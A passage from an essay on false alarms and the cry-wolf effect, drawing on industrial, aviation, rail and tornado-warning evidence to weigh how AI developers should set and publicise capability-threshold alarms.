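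| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms permanently on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |

These limits reflect how many alarms an operator has time to handle, whether the alarms are true or false. At Milford Haven many of the 275 alarms may have been accurate, since one fault in a refinery can push dozens of measurements out of range. A plant could also meet the limits by deleting useful alarms. The standards therefore call for a review in which a team of engineers and operators justifies each alarm and records the reason.

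Reviewing alarms can be productive because a few of them often cause most of the activations. At one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average rate by 26%. This is good evidence that a review reduces the workload, but it doesn't show that the plant became safer.

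### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air jumbo jet flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter from the American accident investigators, describes a system that should have helped by alerting air traffic controllers when an aircraft descends too low, so that they can warn the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had deliberately switched the system off in almost all of the area around Guam.

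Staff had prepared the change in 1993 to stop numerous nuisance alerts, according to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). The system had covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, and the new software limited alerts to the outermost mile, which removed about 96% of the area. The staff reportedly meant this to last only until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The change took effect in February 1995. FAA evaluators noticed it that July but left it in place, and new software kept it in 1996.

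According to the investigators' conclusions in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the system with its original settings would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact, enough time for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to climb. The investigators listed the switched-off warning as a contributing factor, but gave the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and flying and the other crew members' failure to check them. The captain had also failed to react properly to a cockpit warning and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing, so he might have ignored the tower as well.

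The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with settings that reduced the false alerts to about 18 a day. At that rate, controllers would have dealt with roughly 16,000 false alerts during the two and a half years the system was off. At half a minute each, that is about 137 hours of work, which is very little for a good chance of saving 228 people. This assumes controllers would still have paid attention to the one alert that mattered.

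The FAA then checked all 193 sites with the system. It found one where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar and, through a test flight, another where someone had switched off the alerts in one area without the agency's knowledge. People who hear a nuisance alarm every day have a strong reason to silence it, and nothing then reminds them to turn it back on. The ISA and EEMUA documents address this by letting operators "shelve" an alarm for a limited time, after which it comes back automatically.

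### Gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

The evidence about Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 people, is more disputed. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) cites testimony from the rig's chief electronics technician that the crew routinely set some gas detectors to "inhibited". Inhibited detectors still reported gas to a control panel but did not sound an alarm. In testimony quoted by Claims Journal (2010), the technician said managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms.

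Transocean, which owned the rig, disagreed, saying that crew members had heard alarms and that an inspection that April had found no inhibited detectors except those being serviced, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. Both accounts could be partly true, since the crew could have inhibited some detectors and left others working.

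The Coast Guard's findings suggest that the crew's response to the alarms was a bigger problem than silent detectors. Several gas alarms reached the bridge, but nobody there shut down the engines. A shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area, but the crew had no training or procedure that told them when to do it. They also didn't sound the general alarm after two detectors went off, although their procedures required it. An alarm is of little use if nobody has decided beforehand how to respond to it, which is also Karnofsky's argument for if-then commitments.

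Other safety equipment on the rig had been out of action for much longer. The crew had bypassed an automatic system designed to cut electrical power when ventilation protections failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had been bypassed for five years, and that the company did the same across its whole fleet. An audit seven months before the explosion found a fire and gas panel in the drilling cabin showing so many faults that the system didn't work, which the driller on duty hadn't known.

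### A missing train in Washington

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report attributed the collision to a faulty track circuit, the electrical device that detects a train on a section of line. The circuit failed to detect the stopped train, so the control system signalled to the train behind that the line was clear.

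The circuit had been failing to detect trains for five days, since workers replaced some of its equipment. But the control centre's computers were producing thousands of track-circuit alarms a week, nearly all for faults that endangered nobody, and the staff had long since stopped treating them as urgent. Nobody had switched the alarms off, but the dangerous fault looked like all the others, so staff could overlook it even without a sudden flood of alarms.

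Raising the criterion would not have solved this, because a train the system had stopped detecting and a harmless glitch produced much the same alarm. The investigators put more weight on a better test. Metro's engineers had developed a procedure that could detect this kind of fault after two near-collisions in 2005, but the company never made it routine. In detection theory terms, using that procedure would have increased d′.

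### Experiments on trust in alarms

Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms, which accident reports can't separate from the effects of bad training or broken equipment. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a series of such experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. Bodily signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. He called this the false alarm effect. However, Breznitz measured fear, and people can take a sensible precaution, such as putting on a seat belt, without being frightened.

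In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students working on a demanding task with alarms of known reliability. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they answered roughly half of the alarms from a system that was right half the time. The others tended to answer nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

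Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they prove true, is usually a mistake, though it feels reasonable. If three alarms in four are true and both errors are equally bad, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers three in four at random is right only 62.5% of the time. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, people should answer every alarm even if most are false.

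In the earlier worked example, the lenient criterion would lose its advantage if people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. Answering 19% of its alarms at random, they would act on about 18 of the 90 dangerous models it flags, compared with about 16 of the 24 flagged by the strict criterion, where they would answer 66% of alarms. If a missed dangerous model counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the lenient criterion would then do slightly worse overall, because people would answer more false alarms.

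Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether an automatic monitor does more harm by giving false alarms or by missing failures. They distinguished compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (continuing other work while it is silent). Thirty-two students did a tracking task and watched for system failures with the monitor's help. When the monitor tended to miss failures, the students relied on it less. When it tended to give false alarms, they complied with it less and relied on it less, and their overall performance suffered more.

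This is the best experimental reason to treat false alarms as more harmful than they seem. It doesn't show that they are worse than misses in general, because the students worked in a simulation, where a missed failure could not kill anyone. The experiment measured how each error changed people's behaviour, and a developer would still have to weigh those changes against the harm from an attack.

Evidence from experienced professionals points the other way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 alerts from actual operations warning that two aircraft were getting too close. Overall, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly.

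The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger for themselves, much as the nurses in Philadelphia seemed to judge which monitors needed attention. The students in the laboratory had less experience and had to do another task at the same time. Wickens worked on both studies, so the difference probably doesn't come from rival schools using different methods. False alarms seem to do less damage when the people who receive them can check the danger quickly and know what they are looking for.

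This fits the accidents too. The staff in Washington couldn't tell from an alarm whether the system had stopped detecting a train, and the operators at Milford Haven had no process overview to help them sort 275 alarms.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings in the United States are a useful test of the cry-wolf effect among the public, because about three in four are false and people who ignore a true one may die. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

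Deaths are a much better measure than questionnaire answers. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false warnings may differ from other places in ways the adjustment missed, such as how well people can see a storm coming or how far they are from shelter.

Surveys have since looked for the missing step, with mixed results.

| Study | What it found |
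|---|---|
| Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), *False Alarms and Missed Events* | People who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and were less likely to say they would take shelter. Their views partly reflected the warnings' real record. |
| Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* | People took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, although their beliefs about the false alarm rate didn't follow the real one. |
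| Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), *Cry Wolf Effect?* | Among 4,162 people in the south-east, a county's false alarm rate did not predict protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. |

The second result is puzzling, because people who don't know how often their local warnings are false can hardly be responding to the rate deliberately. They may be reacting to experiences that the survey questions didn't capture, or something else about those counties may explain their behaviour. The third study is the largest and finds no cry-wolf effect, but it relies on people's own accounts of what they do or would do. On balance, false tornado warnings probably weaken the response somewhat, but people clearly still take shelter even though three in four warnings are false.

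Simmons and Sutter also asked whether forecasters could save lives by issuing warnings more or less readily. They concluded that forecasters could not, because the lives saved by longer warning times and the lives lost to extra false alarms would roughly cancel out. This is the expected result when the criterion is already close to the best one, since a small change in either direction then makes almost no difference. It suggests that leaving the criterion alone can be the right response to a cry-wolf effect.

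Telling people the probability of danger may help more than reducing false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. More false alarms made them trust the advice less and follow it less often, but a modest cut in false alarms brought no clear improvement. When the volunteers were told the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This supports graded warnings, at least when forecasters can estimate the probability reliably. AI developers have resolved only one alarm, so they have far less evidence for such estimates than meteorologists, who check thousands of forecasts against the weather each year.

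### What applies to AI thresholds

Alarm overload, the problem at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, hardly arises with capability thresholds. The alarm-rate standards allow an operator one alarm every ten minutes. The best-documented alarms from Anthropic and OpenAI have come months apart, so nobody will miss one among 274 others in a quarter of an hour. For the same reason, hospital counts of alarms per bed are little help in deciding where a developer should set its criterion.

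The monitoring that follows an alarm could overload reviewers. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for checking each of its most serious monitoring alerts, and a reviewer who needed all of that time could check only 16 in an eight-hour shift. The industrial standards are a sensible model for this monitoring, including their rules that someone must justify each alarm and that an alarm can be silenced only for a limited time.

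An ignored memo written before the Three Mile Island accident is a closer parallel to the threshold decision than the alarms in the plant's control room. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system, noticed that operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off their emergency cooling. The engineer warned in the memo that the same error could cause a very serious accident and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. The commission found that people in the industry often raised and studied safety problems without carrying them through to a solution. The company had plenty of time to act on this single, accurate, written warning, and false alarms played no part in its failure to do so.

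**Credibility.** A company's alarm works partly by persuading other people to act, so it would matter if they believed it less. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that people act on the next true one by a fraction L. The total harm from a false alarm is then C_FA + L × C_miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and L is 5%, this loss of credibility doubles the harm from a false alarm, and the minimum probability that justifies an alarm rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. If L is 25%, it rises to 23%.

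Nobody knows L for AI. The calculation also applies only to benefits that depend on other people. A developer's filters on its own model work whether or not anyone else believes its warnings, so L is close to zero for that decision. The developer could add its own safeguards at a low probability of danger and wait for a higher one before asking rivals or governments to make sacrifices. Anthropic found that "we can't rule it out" persuaded few people outside the company. It should still publish the low-probability cases, since outsiders can't check a decision they don't hear about, but it can do so without calling for action.

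In the experiments, people lost trust because they soon found out which alarms were false. With AI thresholds they rarely find out, because most alarms stay unresolved for a year or more. This could protect the companies' credibility, or it could lead people to judge alarms badly, for example by counting an alarm as false because no disaster followed. Good safeguards would make that mistake more likely, because they prevent the attacks that would have shown that the alarm was correct.

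Unlike air traffic controllers, officials usually can't check an AI company's warning for themselves, because they can't examine the model. They also know that the company has a commercial interest in making the model sound powerful. If controllers avoided the cry-wolf effect because they could check alarms, giving government testers early access to models would make warnings more credible as well as more accurate.

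Members of the public differ from both groups because they can do little to protect themselves. Someone who hears a tornado warning can go to the basement, but someone who hears that a model may help people make biological weapons has no particular action to take at home. The public's response is mainly political, in what they ask of companies and governments, and the tornado studies didn't measure that.

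The executives who make the decision know more about their company's model than anyone else, so they are unlikely to overlook the alarm. But like the staff at Guam, they have to live with its inconvenience and can change its settings, which puts them under pressure to silence it. People can silence an alarm without deciding that safety doesn't matter. The staff at Guam, for example, had a real problem with nuisance alerts and planned to fix it properly later.

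The comparison has limits. The alerts at Guam really were a nuisance, but nobody has shown that an AI company's threshold alarm was false. Anthropic also publishes and explains its revisions, including the one that raised its automated-research threshold just as its models were getting close to it, so critics can dispute them. They couldn't do that at Guam because the FAA didn't document its change.

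Publishing a change doesn't make it temporary, however. A developer that finds a threshold unworkable could shelve it, as industrial operators shelve alarms, by suspending it for a fixed period such as six months. The old rule would then return unless the company had adopted a better one. The restored system at Guam suggests that a better one may not take long to build once someone has to do it.

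The Washington collision suggests a different risk for precautionary alarms. If a company routinely rates every new model High, a rating that reflects a sudden jump in danger may look like all the others. OpenAI has partly avoided this by keeping a separate Critical level. The alarm about Astra was the first at that level, so it stood out even though the company had rated earlier models High for months. Critical ratings might stand out less if several models in a row received them.

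### Whether AI warnings have lost force

No study appears to track how officials or the public respond to successive AI warnings, so nobody can say with confidence whether the warnings are becoming less effective. The closest evidence comes from repeated Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025.

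These figures show no sign that people have become indifferent, but they are a poor test of the cry-wolf effect. Someone may worry about AI because of jobs or schoolwork and ignore a company's safety announcements. The share of people who are concerned could also stay at about half while trust in the companies' warnings fell.

Official reactions don't show an obvious decline either. California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, and the near-panic over Mythos came seven years after the mockery of GPT-2. But the models became much more capable over this period, and a stronger warning about a more dangerous model can get a bigger reaction even if people discount warnings more than they used to.

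Researchers could separate these effects by giving people the same description of a dangerous model and varying only what they learn about the company's earlier alarms. One group would read that those alarms had proved true, another that they had proved false, and a third that nobody knew whether they were true. Emergency officials would be more informative participants than students, given how differently the air traffic controllers behaved. The experiment would give a first estimate of L without waiting for a real false alarm.
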